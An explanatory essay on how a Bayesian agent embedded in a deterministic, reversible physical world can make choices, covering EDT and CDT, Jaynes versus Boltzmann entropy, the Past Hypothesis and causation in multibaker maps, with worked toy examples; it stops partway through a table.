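# Agency and free choice for a Bayesian agent inside a physical world it models

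## What does it mean for a Bayesian agent to model the physical world it is part of?

Bayesian decision theory is about how an agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. It has degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability, gives each outcome a utility (a number for how good the outcome is), and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Real agents are part of the physical world they model, but most treatments place the agent outside the system it reasons about. An agent that is part of the world it models is called an embedded agent. It is made of the same matter as the rest of that world, so a complete description of the world includes the agent's body, its reasoning and the act it is about to perform. Explaining why this causes trouble requires a little physics and probability theory.

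### Microstates, macrostates and laws

A physical system's microstate is its complete physical description at one time. For a gas in a box, treated classically, this means the position and momentum of every molecule, six numbers for each (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, 2023). The world as a whole also has a microstate, which includes the molecules in the agent's brain or circuits.

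People measure large-scale properties, such as temperature or the position of a pointer, rather than microstates. A macrostate is a set of microstates that share such properties. If two molecules in a gas trade places, the microstate changes but the temperature and pressure stay the same. Every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, and this division of the space of microstates is called a coarse-graining.

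Laws of motion describe how a system's microstate changes over time. On the encyclopedia's definition, they are deterministic when every state has exactly one past and exactly one future. Deterministic laws are reversible in one sense, because we can work out both earlier and later microstates from the present one. Many laws also meet a stronger condition, time-reversal invariance, which means that if they allow a process, they also allow the same process in reverse. For example, classical mechanics allows a gas to spread from one half of a box to fill the whole box, and it also allows the reverse, although nobody ever sees the reverse happen.

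According to *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023), physicists widely believe that the fundamental microscopic laws are deterministic and CPT symmetric. CPT symmetry means that the laws keep their form if one reverses time, mirrors space and swaps matter with antimatter all at once. Quantum measurement complicates this view, and philosophers have mostly conducted the debate in classical terms.

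They also work with models much simpler than a gas. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) uses the baker's map, which stretches a square in one direction, squeezes it by the same factor in the other, then cuts it and rearranges the pieces into a square. An equivalent version is a row of digits that shifts by one place at each step, bringing a new digit to the only position where it can affect anything large. The rule is deterministic, but to an observer who cannot see the row, the digits arrive like throws of a die.

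### Beliefs about microstates

An agent that does not know the microstate can still assign probabilities to the possible ones, and its initial assignment is called its prior. When evidence arrives, it updates by conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as setting the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplying the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. This preserves the ratios among the remaining probabilities, so if one remaining microstate was twice as probable as another, it still is.

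In this setting, a proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true. For example, "The pointer reads 1" is a set of microstates, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. A fully Bayesian prior is one probability distribution over all microstates, which describe the agent's own body and choices too. The agent changes this distribution only by conditioning.

Conditioning cannot raise the probability of a possibility that starts at zero, so it matters what the prior leaves out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes realizability as the assumption that the prior gives positive probability to the environment that generates the observations. For an embedded agent, the assumption must also cover the agent's acts, because the same world produces its acts and its observations. A prior is therefore realizable if it gives positive probability to the process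 that actually produces both. This is a demanding condition for an agent smaller than the world it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises a version of this difficulty called the grain-of-truth problem, which is whether embedded Bayesian agents fall within the class of hypotheses they use. Several of the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning fail without realizability, but the conflict between physics and choice arises even when it holds.

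### Acts outside the probability space and acts inside it

Since Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, theorists have usually written a decision problem as a table. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat. The rows are the acts (live on the boat, stay in the home town), the columns are the states of the world (the boat is seaworthy, or it is not), and each cell holds an outcome, such as life on a boat with storm damage. The agent assigns probabilities only to the states, because it chooses the act itself.

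*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) explicitly distinguishes decision variables from random variables. In its example, a person with a headache decides whether to take two aspirins. How long the headache lasts is a random variable, while whether the person takes the aspirins is a decision variable, which is under their free choice and has no probability distribution. Each act a has a hypothetical distribution P_a over what would follow if the person performed it, and the person chooses the act whose P_a they like best. Dawid leaves external manipulation as an undefined primitive, which is easy to grasp intuitively but philosophically contentious. Leaving it undefined is reasonable for a statistician who advises on headaches.

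An embedded agent's prior over microstates also covers its own actions, because the hand that reaches for the aspirin is made of molecules. "I take the aspirin" is therefore the set of microstates in whose history the agent takes it, and this set has a probability. Decision theorists have had a framework of this sort since the 1960s. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* contrasts Savage's approach with that of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which "I choose X" is one of the agent's propositions, just like "it rains". Isaac Levi argued that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record, hold that they are meaningful and often needed for deliberation.

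Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures, so he chooses well by finding the best input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and which action she takes is "just another fact about the environment". Only one action occurs, and she has no function into which she could put the others. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is in Alexei's position. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist and studies a variant, joint AIXI, in which a single distribution covers both the agent's actions and its percepts.

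### Two rules for ranking acts

Emmy lacks Dawid's P_a. She has one distribution over everything and must extract a separate forecast for each act from it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) sets out the two main ways to do this. Let s be a hidden state of the world, a the act, e what the agent then experiences, and u(e) its utility. The hidden state may influence both the act and the experience, so the joint distribution is P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a), where the bar means "given".

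Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on the act being performed:

EDT: choose the a that maximizes Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a).

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected utility of what they would bring about:

CDT: choose the a that maximizes Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s).

The expression do(a) stands for an intervention that sets the act to a, cuts it off from its own causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The formulas differ only in the last factor. EDT treats the act as evidence about the hidden state and uses P(s | a), while CDT keeps P(s). An act can have effects and also be evidence. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, looking at cat pictures online may be a way to procrastinate and also evidence of bad air in the room.

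The EDT and CDT formulas each need something that a prior over microstates may not supply. The conditional probability in EDT exists only if the act has a probability above zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, so an agent certain that it will not do something has no conditional expectation for doing it. CDT needs more, because its do-operation makes sense only once someone has specified a causal graph, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which, and a list of microstates with probabilities does not include one. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis formulated CDT without the do-operation, by averaging over the factors that the agent's act cannot influence, but the agent must then know which factors those are. Jeffrey paired his framework with EDT, but one can also state causal rules within it, so putting acts inside the probability space does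 not settle how to rank them.

Both rules assume that the agent has a choice to make. They need only a modest notion of free choice, in which the agent compares several acts and the comparison determines which one it performs. The comparison may be a deterministic physical process in a brain or a circuit. This definition does not settle the old dispute over whether people want more than this from free will.

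### The sealed-record example

A world with 20 microstates is small enough to check by hand. It contains a bit U, which is 0 or 1, and a number N, which runs from 0 to 9. Both are hidden from the agent, whose prior gives each of the 20 combinations a probability of 1/20. The world also contains two visible registers, each able to show 0 or 1. One is a record R, which copies U before the agent acts and stays sealed until afterwards. The other shows the agent's act A, which equals U unless N = 0, when it is the opposite of U. Like the digit on the conveyor belt, N has a definite value but looks random to anyone who cannot see it.

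The agent receives $10 if R = 1, and $1 more if A = 0.

A reversible law can copy U into a blank register R by adding U to R, with the convention that 1 + 1 = 0. It cannot overwrite R with U, because the final state would then be the same whether R had been 0 or 1, and so would not determine the earlier state. In the example, R and A both start at 0. At step one the law replaces R with R + U. At step two it replaces A with A + f, where f is U if N is not 0, and 1 − U if N is 0. R now equals U and A now equals f, as the example requires.

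Undoing this is easy. U and N have not changed, so U and f still have their old values, and adding each of them a second time restores the blank registers, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 both equal 0. Counting every possible setting of the two registers, the world has 20 × 4 = 80 conceivable states, and each step pairs every one of them with exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor. A film of the process run backwards would show the same two operations in the opposite order. The prior gives positive probability only to the 20 states with blank registers, so U and N are enough to name the microstate. (The blank start is a miniature of the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy.)

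After both steps, the visible registers sort the 20 microstates into four macrostates:

| Record R (equal to U) | Act A | Values of N | Microstates | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 9 | 0.45 | $10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | $11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 9 | 9 | 0.45 | $1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | $0 |

The act A = 1 is a set of ten microstates, nine with U = 1 and one with U = 0, so P(A=1) = 10/20 = 0.5. To condition on A = 1, the agent sets the probability of the other ten microstates to zero and doubles the probability of each remaining one from 1/20 to 1/10. Nine of the remaining ten have U = 1, so P(U=1 | A=1) = 9/10 = 0.9. Because R always equals U, the probability that the sealed record shows 1 given A = 1 is also 0.9, even though R was fixed before the agent acted.

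The example fits the graph that Everitt and colleagues use, with U as the hidden state, P(U=1) = 0.5 and P(A=1 | U=1) = 0.9. They require their models to give every act a positive probability in every hidden state, since otherwise the agent could not consider the act at all. The example meets this requirement when the hidden state is U alone, which describes the world coarsely, because either act can occur with either value of U. It fails when the hidden state is U and N together, which describes the world completely, because their values leave only one act possible.

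### The conflict

Suppose the actual microstate is U = 1, N = 4. Before deliberation begins, this microstate already settles that the agent will perform A = 1. The agent still has to act, and to act for reasons it must compare A = 1 with A = 0, which never occurs in its world. It can make this comparison only because it does not know the microstate, which suggests that its alternatives are a product of its ignorance.

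This is harder to accept when there is more than one observer. A second observer who has seen that U = 1 gives A = 1 a probability of 0.9, while the agent gives it 0.5. Someone who also knew N would give it 1. These observers can assign different probabilities without conflict, but they must still be able to agree on macroscopic facts, such as what the record shows once someone opens it and whether a gas has spread through its box. Presumably they must also be able to agree that R is a record of U and that the agent's act did not produce it. If entropy, causes and records all come from one agent's prior, it is unclear why observers with different priors should agree about any of them.

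Giving up any one of these claims would reduce the tension between them but create another problem. If the microstate did not settle the agent's act, the agent would stand outside physics, as Alexei stands outside his game. If the agent did not compare options, it would only be watching itself behave. And if observers could not agree on macroscopic facts, the agent would have no public world to act in, and nobody else could check whether its money had arrived.

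## Can a prior over microstates account for entropy and other macroscopic facts?

Entropy is a good test of whether macroscopic facts can come from one agent's prior. Engineers calculate changes in entropy from temperatures and heat flows, and by the second law of thermodynamics it does not fall in an isolated system. Yet on an influential definition by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, the entropy of a gas is an ideal observer's uncertainty about its microstate. He held that statistical mechanics, which derives thermodynamics from the motions of molecules, is an application of Bayesian inference.

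The usual measure of this uncertainty is the Gibbs-Shannon entropy. If the observer gives each microstate x the probability p(x), it is

H = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

For n equally likely microstates, the entropy is log₂ n bits, so 8 microstates give 3 bits and 32 give 5. Each bit corresponds to one yes-or-no question the observer would need answered to identify the exact microstate.

### Why a Bayesian's entropy should fall

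An observer who keeps learning about a gas becomes less uncertain about it. In *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* (2004), Cosma Shalizi used this to prove that entropy should go down. He assumes that the laws of motion are invertible, that the observer updates by Bayes's rule, and that thermodynamic entropy equals H, the observer's uncertainty about the gas's microstate.

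Suppose the observer starts with some distribution over microstates, with entropy H. As the system evolves, the observer moves each microstate's probability to its successor. No two microstates share a successor, so the probabilities keep their values and H does not change. (For continuous positions and momenta, the motion must also preserve volume, which it does in classical mechanics.) When the observer reads an instrument and conditions on the result, H falls on average over the possible readings, unless the reading has nothing to do with the microstate. A single reading can still raise H, for example when the observer is 90 percent sure of one microstate and the reading counts against it.

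For example, a toy gas might have 40 microstates, each given by a lane k from 1 to 8 and a position p from 0 to 4. At each time step, p goes up by one, returning to 0 after 4, while k stays the same. The gas is confined to one half of its box when p = 0 and spread out otherwise, so the macrostate "confined" contains 8 microstates and "spread" contains 32. The law is reversible. It also has no preferred direction in time, because counting p down instead of up takes the gas through the same sequence of macrostates.

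At tick 0 the observer sees that the gas is confined and considers the 8 microstates equally likely, so H is 3 bits. At tick 1 all 8 have moved into "spread", a macrostate with 32 microstates, or 5 bits. But the observer knows that p = 1, so only 8 of the 32 are possible and H is still 3 bits. Seeing that the gas has spread gives the observer no new information, because all 8 candidates lead to it. If a detector reveals one bit of k at each tick from tick 2, halving the number of candidates each time, H falls to 2 bits, then 1, then 0, while the gas stays spread out.

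In a real gas, ordinary gauges can provide some of the information the detector would, since microstates from the same macrostate may later give different readings. The baker's map is an extreme case. It is equivalent to shifting a row of digits by one place at each step, so an observer who can read only one position keeps learning new digits of the original row indefinitely.

Ice does melt in warm water, so at least one of Shalizi's assumptions must be wrong. He thinks it is the identification of entropy with uncertainty. In a blog post about the proof, *Paradox! Stone-Cold Paradox! Get It Before It's Warm!* (2004), he summarizes the Bayesian view, unfairly by his own admission, as the claim that water boils because he becomes sufficiently ignorant of its molecules. Giving up invertible laws instead would abandon the original problem of statistical mechanics, which is to explain how irreversible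 behavior arises from reversible laws. It might also fail, because the microscopic motion would have to produce enough uncertainty to outweigh whatever the observer learned. Otherwise, observing the water closely enough would keep it from boiling.

### Using only the present macrostate

Jaynes's own derivation of the second law avoids Shalizi's conclusion because the observer updates differently. The observer starts with the highest-H distribution that fits the first macroscopic measurement. This distribution evolves without changing H and predicts a new value for the measured quantity. The observer then finds the highest-H distribution that fits the new value alone. The evolved distribution also fits that value, so the new distribution's H is at least as high, and entropy cannot fall.

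In the toy gas, this observer spreads its probability evenly over the current macrostate at every tick:

| Tick | Macrostate | Detector readings so far | H after full conditioning | H using the current macrostate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | confined | 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 1 | spread | 0 | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| 2 | spread | 1 | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| 3 | spread | 2 | 1 bit | 5 bits |
| 4 | spread | 3 | 0 bits | 5 bits |

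The last column behaves as thermodynamic entropy should, but at tick 1 the observer gives positive probability to 24 microstates that its observation at tick 0 ruled out. Giving them positive probability again is not conditioning, and it makes the observer's predictions worse. At tick 5 the gas returns to the confined macrostate. An observer who had conditioned on every observation would expect this with certainty, while one who used only the macrostate at tick 4 would give it a probability of 8/32, or 0.25.

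Shalizi considers this way of updating incoherent. He appeals to Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent that does not condition will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. He also shows that the maximum entropy principle does not justify forgetting the first measurement. If the observer maximizes H subject to both measurements, the result cannot have a higher H than the distribution that fits the first measurement alone. In the toy gas, H under both constraints is 3 bits. Jaynes himself used a system's history to explain spin-echo experiments, in which atomic spins appear to have lost their order until a pulse restores it.

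A practical defense of forgetting is that an agent with limited computing power might do well to drop some of what it knows. Someone who has just let a drop of ink fall into the left side of a glass of water knows something about the microstate that a later visitor does not. Once the ink has mixed, this knowledge doesn't help predict the color of the water or get work out of it, and keeping track of it would take an enormous calculation. Shalizi replies that whether forgetting is a good approximation depends on how thoroughly the dynamics mix the microstates, and that Jaynes had hoped to avoid such questions. Someone with a faster computer could also track the history for longer, and so make the entropy fall just by watching. And a distribution being convenient does not explain why the heat flowing out of a real object should match its entropy.

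Parker (2006), in *Thermodynamics, Reversibility and Jaynes' Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, defends Jaynes by accepting that the asymmetry of thermodynamics is an asymmetry of inference. Statistical mechanics is then a theory of what to expect from a system given limited knowledge, and its distributions need not describe how the system came about. This position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up on deriving a physical asymmetry from statistical mechanics. Parker allows that irreversibility may have a physical origin, but does not try to explain it.

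### The observer's memory

An embedded agent has to store its observations in a physical object, which suggests another reply to Shalizi. On this reply, the gas loses entropy when the agent learns about it, but the agent's memory, or the heat from its brain, offsets the loss. In his blog post, Shalizi allows that this might be true of the total entropy, but points out that the system's own entropy would still fall. When physicists say that the entropy of a melting ice cube and its water goes up, they are not counting the observer's brain.

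An observer also need not export entropy at the time it observes. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* considers Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses its knowledge of molecules to put them in order. The demon's memory starts blank and the system is in a complicated state x, so the pair is (0, x). The demon copies x into its memory, giving (x, x), and then uses the copy to clear the system, giving (x, 0). Both steps are reversible, and the pair contains one x worth of information throughout. The demon cannot then wipe its memory to reach (0, 0), because a reversible law cannot send every possible x to the same state. To clear the memory, it must move the information elsewhere, for instance into its surroundings as heat. Landauer's principle puts the minimum heat at k_B T ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant.

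This example shows the mistake more clearly than the memory reply does. At (x, x) the demon has zero uncertainty about the system's state, but nothing has happened to the system yet. The system's own entropy falls only when the demon acts on it.

### Entropy without an observer

Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy does not mention beliefs at all. As Chen (2020), in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, sets it out, the entropy of a system in microstate X is

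S_B(X) = k_B log (volume of the macrostate that contains X).

The Boltzmann entropy of the toy gas is 3 bits when the gas is confined and 5 bits when it has spread, whatever anyone knows about k. An observer's Gibbs-Shannon entropy equals the Boltzmann entropy when the observer's distribution is uniform over the macrostate, which is why Jaynes's procedure gave the right numbers. Shalizi recommends Boltzmann's definition and notes that someone can accept it and still treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

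The definition also suggests why entropy increases. Macrostates differ enormously in size, and the equilibrium macrostate, in which a gas has spread evenly through its box, takes up almost all of the available volume. Unless the dynamics are very contrived, a typical microstate in a small macrostate will move into larger and larger ones. Chen acknowledges that this is plausible but not proven in general. Entropy can also fall, as it does in the toy gas, where it returns to 3 bits every five ticks. Real gases in a closed box eventually do something similar, but only after far longer than the age of the universe.

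Boltzmann's definition needs a coarse-graining. Somebody has to decide which large-scale properties count and how finely to divide them, and Chen points out that without exact choices the boundaries between macrostates are vague, and so is the entropy. He also expects that some divisions will support better scientific generalizations than others because of the forces that actually exist. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* tries to reduce this dependence. It develops an algorithmic entropy, due to Péter Gács, which one can assign to a single state:

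S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x).

Here x is a small cell in the space of microstates, π(x) is the cell's volume, and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of x on a fixed computer. A gas with all its molecules in one corner has low algorithmic entropy because a short program can print the repeated coordinates.

For nearly all cells inside an easily described macrostate, the result is close to Boltzmann's. The two differ when a state has a pattern that the macroscopic variables don't capture. A long string of digits from a simple calculation may look random, but K is small because a short program produces it, and in principle one can use this pattern to do work.

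The paper describes an example in which averaging over beliefs gives the wrong answer. A robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Someone who calculates the available work from an equal mixture of the two cases gets half a charge, but the robot can do either a full charge of work or none. The algorithmic entropy of the robot's actual state gives the right amount in each case.

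One drawback of this definition is that nobody can compute K in general, although any program that prints x gives an upper limit. Another is that the entropy depends slightly on the choice of computer. If two computers each need a 12-gigabyte program to imitate the other, the entropies defined with them differ by at most 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for an object of everyday size.

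More importantly, the cells cannot be infinitely fine. If the exact microstate evolves by a simple deterministic rule, K can hardly change, because the old description together with the rule gives the new one. K can rise meaningfully only if the cells are coarse enough that the motion between them looks random. The proof also assumes that this motion is Markovian, meaning that the present cell alone fixes the probabilities of the future ones. Under this assumption, entropy rarely falls. Apart from small corrections, a drop of more than a thousand bits has a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a thousand bits is only about 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin. The assumption provably holds in some model systems, but when real systems satisfy it is still an open problem.

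Some definitions of entropy do not depend on the agent's prior. But the assumption that chances run from present to future already presupposes a direction of time. Without that assumption, the reasoning that implies entropy will be higher in the future also implies that it was higher in the past.

### The reversibility objection

When a half-melted ice cube sits in a glass of warm water, most of the microstates compatible with what we see lead to a glass with no ice a little later. Because the laws work equally well in both directions of time, most of them also came from a glass with no ice a little earlier. An agent whose prior is uniform over the present macrostate should therefore believe that the ice cube formed by chance out of warm water and is now melting again. In the toy gas, each of the 8 confined microstates has p = 4 one tick earlier and p = 1 one tick later, so the gas was certainly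 spread out before and will be again afterwards.

The agent may remember putting a whole ice cube in the glass. But the memory is also made of matter, so the same reasoning applies to it. Far more microstates contain this memory because of a chance fluctuation than because of an earlier ice cube. Meacham, in *The Meta-Reversibility Objection*, calls the claim that our beliefs about the past are wrong the Skeptical Hypothesis. Given the agent's evidence and the theory that recommends the uniform prior, the probability of this hypothesis is close to 1. The agent therefore cannot be confident both that the theory is true and that its memories are accurate. If it gives up its beliefs about the past, it also loses its reasons for believing in statistical mechanics, which come from books and remembered experiments.

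In the sealed-record example, the record can stop being evidence about U if the prior changes. Suppose that someone opens the record after both steps and finds R = 1 and A = 1. If we replace the original prior, under which both registers start out blank, with a uniform prior over all 80 conceivable states, this observation leaves 20 possibilities, one for each combination of U and N. U is 1 in ten of them and 0 in the other ten, so the probability that U = 1 is 0.5, the same as before anyone looked.

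Running the law backwards shows why. Both registers were blank at the start in only 9 of the 20 possible histories, and U = 1 in all 9. If the agent again assumes a blank start, only these 9 histories remain and R is a reliable record again. The odds against a blank start are modest here because the example is small, but they are enormous for a world full of books, fossils and memories.

Parker argues that when our records agree, as when a diary matches a photograph and a friend's memory, this is good evidence that they are accurate, and that we reason best by trusting them. Meacham reports that most people have found such arguments unpersuasive. The agreement doesn't help an agent with a uniform prior over the present macrostate, because that macrostate already includes it. The agent is comparing only histories that end with the diary and the photograph matching, and most of these are still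 fluctuations.

Meacham also considers letting the agent count everything it has experienced as evidence, but this does not help with anything that happened before it was born. If the agent instead treats the low-entropy beginning of the universe as evidence, the problem disappears, but astronomers could then never have a reason to revise the claim that the universe began with low entropy.

### The Past Hypothesis and the Mentaculus

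The best-known repair comes from the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer, who combine the laws of motion with the Past Hypothesis and a uniform probability distribution over the microstates in the universe's initial macrostate. This package, called the Mentaculus, assigns a probability to every macroscopic proposition about the history of the world. It is therefore very close to a fully Bayesian prior, except that Albert and Loewer regard its probabilities as part of the laws of nature.

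In the Mentaculus, the uniform distribution applies at the beginning of the universe, not to the present macrostate. Most microstates in the small initial macrostate evolve into larger macrostates, so entropy rises. The agent then conditions on its present evidence and keeps only the microstates that lead back to that initial macrostate. Most of the remaining microstates agree with its memories. As Chen notes, this makes the actual present microstate very unusual for its macrostate, since a typical one would lead to higher entropy toward both the past and the future.

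Meacham argues that the Past Hypothesis can do this only if it is a law. Suppose an agent keeps the uniform distribution over all possible beginnings and just adds the claim that the universe started with low entropy. Given the present evidence, the original theory makes that claim extremely improbable, so the agent cannot rationally be confident of it. A law would avoid this problem by ruling out the other beginnings. Chen also argues that the hypothesis could be a fundamental law, partly because it plays the role of one in our inferences and explanations, although many philosophers are reluctant to call a statement about one moment a fundamental law.

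Other critics doubt that the repair works. Chen mentions John Earman, who complains that the entropy of the early universe is not well defined, and Eric Winsberg, who complains that the hypothesis does not explain the behavior of small systems such as a glass of water. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* raises a related difficulty. Starting from a typical microstate explains why entropy later exceeds its initial value, but the argument works only once, because the next day's microstate is already untypical for its macrostate. Typicality alone therefore gives no reason to expect further increases. To fix this, the paper adds the Markovian assumption, which requires the forward motion to keep its ordinary statistics long after the beginning. The Past Hypothesis seems to need some such assumption about the dynamics too. Albert would like the Past Hypothesis to explain even more, including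 why causes come before their effects.

### Meacham's objection

Meacham accepts that the Past Hypothesis answers the original objection, but argues that Bayesians who derive statistical probabilities from a principle of indifference are not entitled to assume it. Such a principle is a rule of rationality for spreading belief over possibilities before any evidence comes in. Jaynes's approach is the most popular version of this view. On this view, an agent assigns low probability to a small macrostate because learning that the world is in it would be very informative.

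An agent like this must also have beliefs about what the laws are. One candidate law is the Past Hypothesis, and another requires the universe to begin in some particular high-entropy macrostate. The agent thought a low-entropy beginning was unlikely to occur by chance because the low-entropy macrostate is small, and that macrostate is just as small if a law requires it. The agent should therefore consider the high-entropy law far more probable. But under that law its memories are almost certainly fluctuations, so the agent is led back to the Skeptical Hypothesis. Meacham calls this the Meta-Reversibility Objection.

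If the agent gives each of the toy gas's 40 microstates equal probability, a spread-out beginning is four times as likely as a confined one. If it carries these probabilities over to the two corresponding laws, it will also consider the law that requires a spread-out beginning four times as likely as the law that requires a confined one. For the universe, the ratio would be so large that no ordinary evidence could overcome it.

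A different principle of indifference could favor low-entropy beginnings, but it would have to treat past and future differently before the agent had any evidence. Meacham doubts that pure reason could justify this. The standard arguments for indifference, from symmetry or from information, count against such a principle.

Meacham thinks Albert and Loewer's account avoids this problem because it assigns chances only given the laws, not to the candidate laws themselves. An agent who accepts the account may therefore start with a high degree of belief in the Past Hypothesis. Meacham compares this to the bias that all inductive reasoning needs. To learn from experience that emeralds are green, an agent must already favor "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are green until next year and blue afterwards". This seems right, but the account then permits belief in the Past Hypothesis without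 giving the agent an independent reason for it. A Bayesian can avoid the problem in the same way, by dropping indifference and putting the bias into its prior.

### What is objective and what depends on the prior

Once the coarse-graining is fixed, the actual microstate determines which macrostate the world is in. When the toy gas has spread, an observer who has worked out k, one who has only glanced at the box, and one who is wrong about k are all looking at a macrostate of 32 microstates. Their beliefs affect how soon they notice but do not change the number. In the same way, the opened record shows 1 or it does not, and the universe either began in a low-entropy macrostate or did not. (Whether the coarse-graining itself reflects somebody's perspective is a separate question.)

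Predicting what a macroscopic object will do next also requires a measure over microstates, but it doesn't have to be one exact measure. Chen describes a version of the Past Hypothesis on which the initial microstate only has to be typical. This version is compatible with many different measures, as long as the same sets of microstates are overwhelmingly large under each. Agents with quite different priors can therefore agree that the ice will melt. They will disagree only if one of them assigns high probability to the rare microstates in which it doesn't. The rules of probability allow such a prior, though it would be strange.

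An agent's beliefs about the past depend much more heavily on its prior. An agent that assigns a reasonable probability to a low-entropy beginning can learn history from its surroundings, but one that starts out indifferent over all microstates cannot, because it will regard each new document as another fluctuation. The two agents could agree that an opened register shows 1 and still disagree about whether it records anything.

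## How can cause and effect arise in a reversible, deterministic world?

Calling the opened register a record of U is partly a causal claim. It means the register shows 1 because U was 1, and would have shown 0 if U had been 0. The laws of motion do not obviously support such claims, because together with the present microstate they determine earlier microstates just as well as later ones. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell observed that nothing in the mathematical laws of physics looks like a cause, and proposed that scientists stop talking about causes.

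Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, explains that an agent that wants to change things has to know which correlations it can use. Smoking and smoker's breath are both correlated with cancer, but giving up smoking lowers the risk and treating the breath does not. On the interventionist account that Ismael adopts, A causes B if there are circumstances in which someone could change B by intervening on A. The problem is then to explain why, in a world with reversible laws, interventions change later events and never seem to change earlier ones.

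### A reversible world with hidden dice

In *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024), Ebtekar and Hutter build a world simple enough to check every step. Their maps belong to a family of models that began with the baker's map. Pierre Gaspard joined many baker's maps into a row that imitates a random walk. In *A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics* (2012), Altaner and Vollmer extended the row to networks that imitate any Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Ebtekar and Hutter add interactions between systems, which are needed for one system to remember another or for an agent to act on its surroundings.

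Each system in their world has a coarse state x that an observer can see, such as the position of a walker or the contents of a memory. It also has a hidden row of digits, endless in both directions, (…, r₋₁, r₀, r₁, r₂, …). Each digit is a whole number from 0 to m − 1, like the result of an m-sided die that has already landed. The coarse state and the row together make up the system's microstate.

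One event happens at each time step. In the simplest kind of event, one system changes from x to x′ under the influence of another system, whose state c stays the same. The changing system's row first shifts one place to the left, which brings a new die, r₁, to the center. Then a rule f_c turns the pair (x, r₁) into a new pair (x′, r₁′) and leaves the other dice unchanged. The rule may depend on c, but it must be one-to-one, meaning that every new pair comes from exactly one old pair. Anyone who knew the microstate could therefore undo the event by applying the inverse rule and shifting the row back.

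These rules are deterministic, so chance enters only through the initial condition. The dice start independent of one another and of the coarse states, and each die is equally likely to show any of its m values. The coarse states may start with any distribution. This initial condition is the model's counterpart of the Past Hypothesis.

The forward probabilities now follow by counting. No earlier event has touched r₁, because an event changes only the die at the center and r₁ has just arrived there. It is therefore still uniform and independent of everything the coarse states have done so far, which gives

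P(x′ | x, c) = (1/m) × (the number of values of r₁ for which f_c turns x into x′).

The right-hand side depends only on the rule for this event. Drawing an arrow from x and c to x′ for every event gives a causal graph, and the probability of a whole coarse history is the probability of its starting point times one such factor for each event. Any two correlated coarse variables therefore have a common cause at an earlier time, where a variable that influences another counts as a common cause of both.

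Because the rule is one-to-one, the probabilities P(x′ | x, c) must sum to one over the starting states x as well as over the final states x′. For a fixed c, m pairs contain a given x′, one for each value of the die, and exactly one old pair leads to each of them. The sum over x is therefore m × 1/m = 1. Probabilities with this property are called doubly stochastic. Ebtekar and Hutter also prove a converse, that any doubly stochastic probabilities that are multiples of 1/m can be produced by a one-to-one rule.

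There is no such formula for the backward probabilities. Undoing the event means applying the inverse rule to (x′, r₁′), and this die is no longer fresh, because the event has just used it to produce x′. By Bayes's theorem,

P(x | x′, c) = P(x′ | x, c) P(x | c) / P(x′ | c).

The factor P(x | c) is the probability that the system was in state x before the event. It depends on the initial condition and on every earlier event that affected x or c.

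### A walk that leaves a record

Ebtekar and Hutter's main example has two systems, a walker on the whole numbers and a memory that stores a number. Both start at 0, and the dice have three sides, so m = 3. At time 1 the walker moves from x to x + r₁ − 1, a step of −1, 0 or 1 with probability 1/3 each. At time 3 it steps again in the same way, using the next die, r₂.

In between, at time 2, the walker's position enters the memory by exclusive-or, written ⊕. This operation compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 ⊕ 3 is 110, or 6. Since 0 ⊕ x = x, a blank memory becomes an exact copy of the position. The sealed-record example used the same operation on single binary digits to copy U into R.

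| Time | Event | Walker | Memory | Walker if r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 0 | Memory if r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | first step | r₁ − 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
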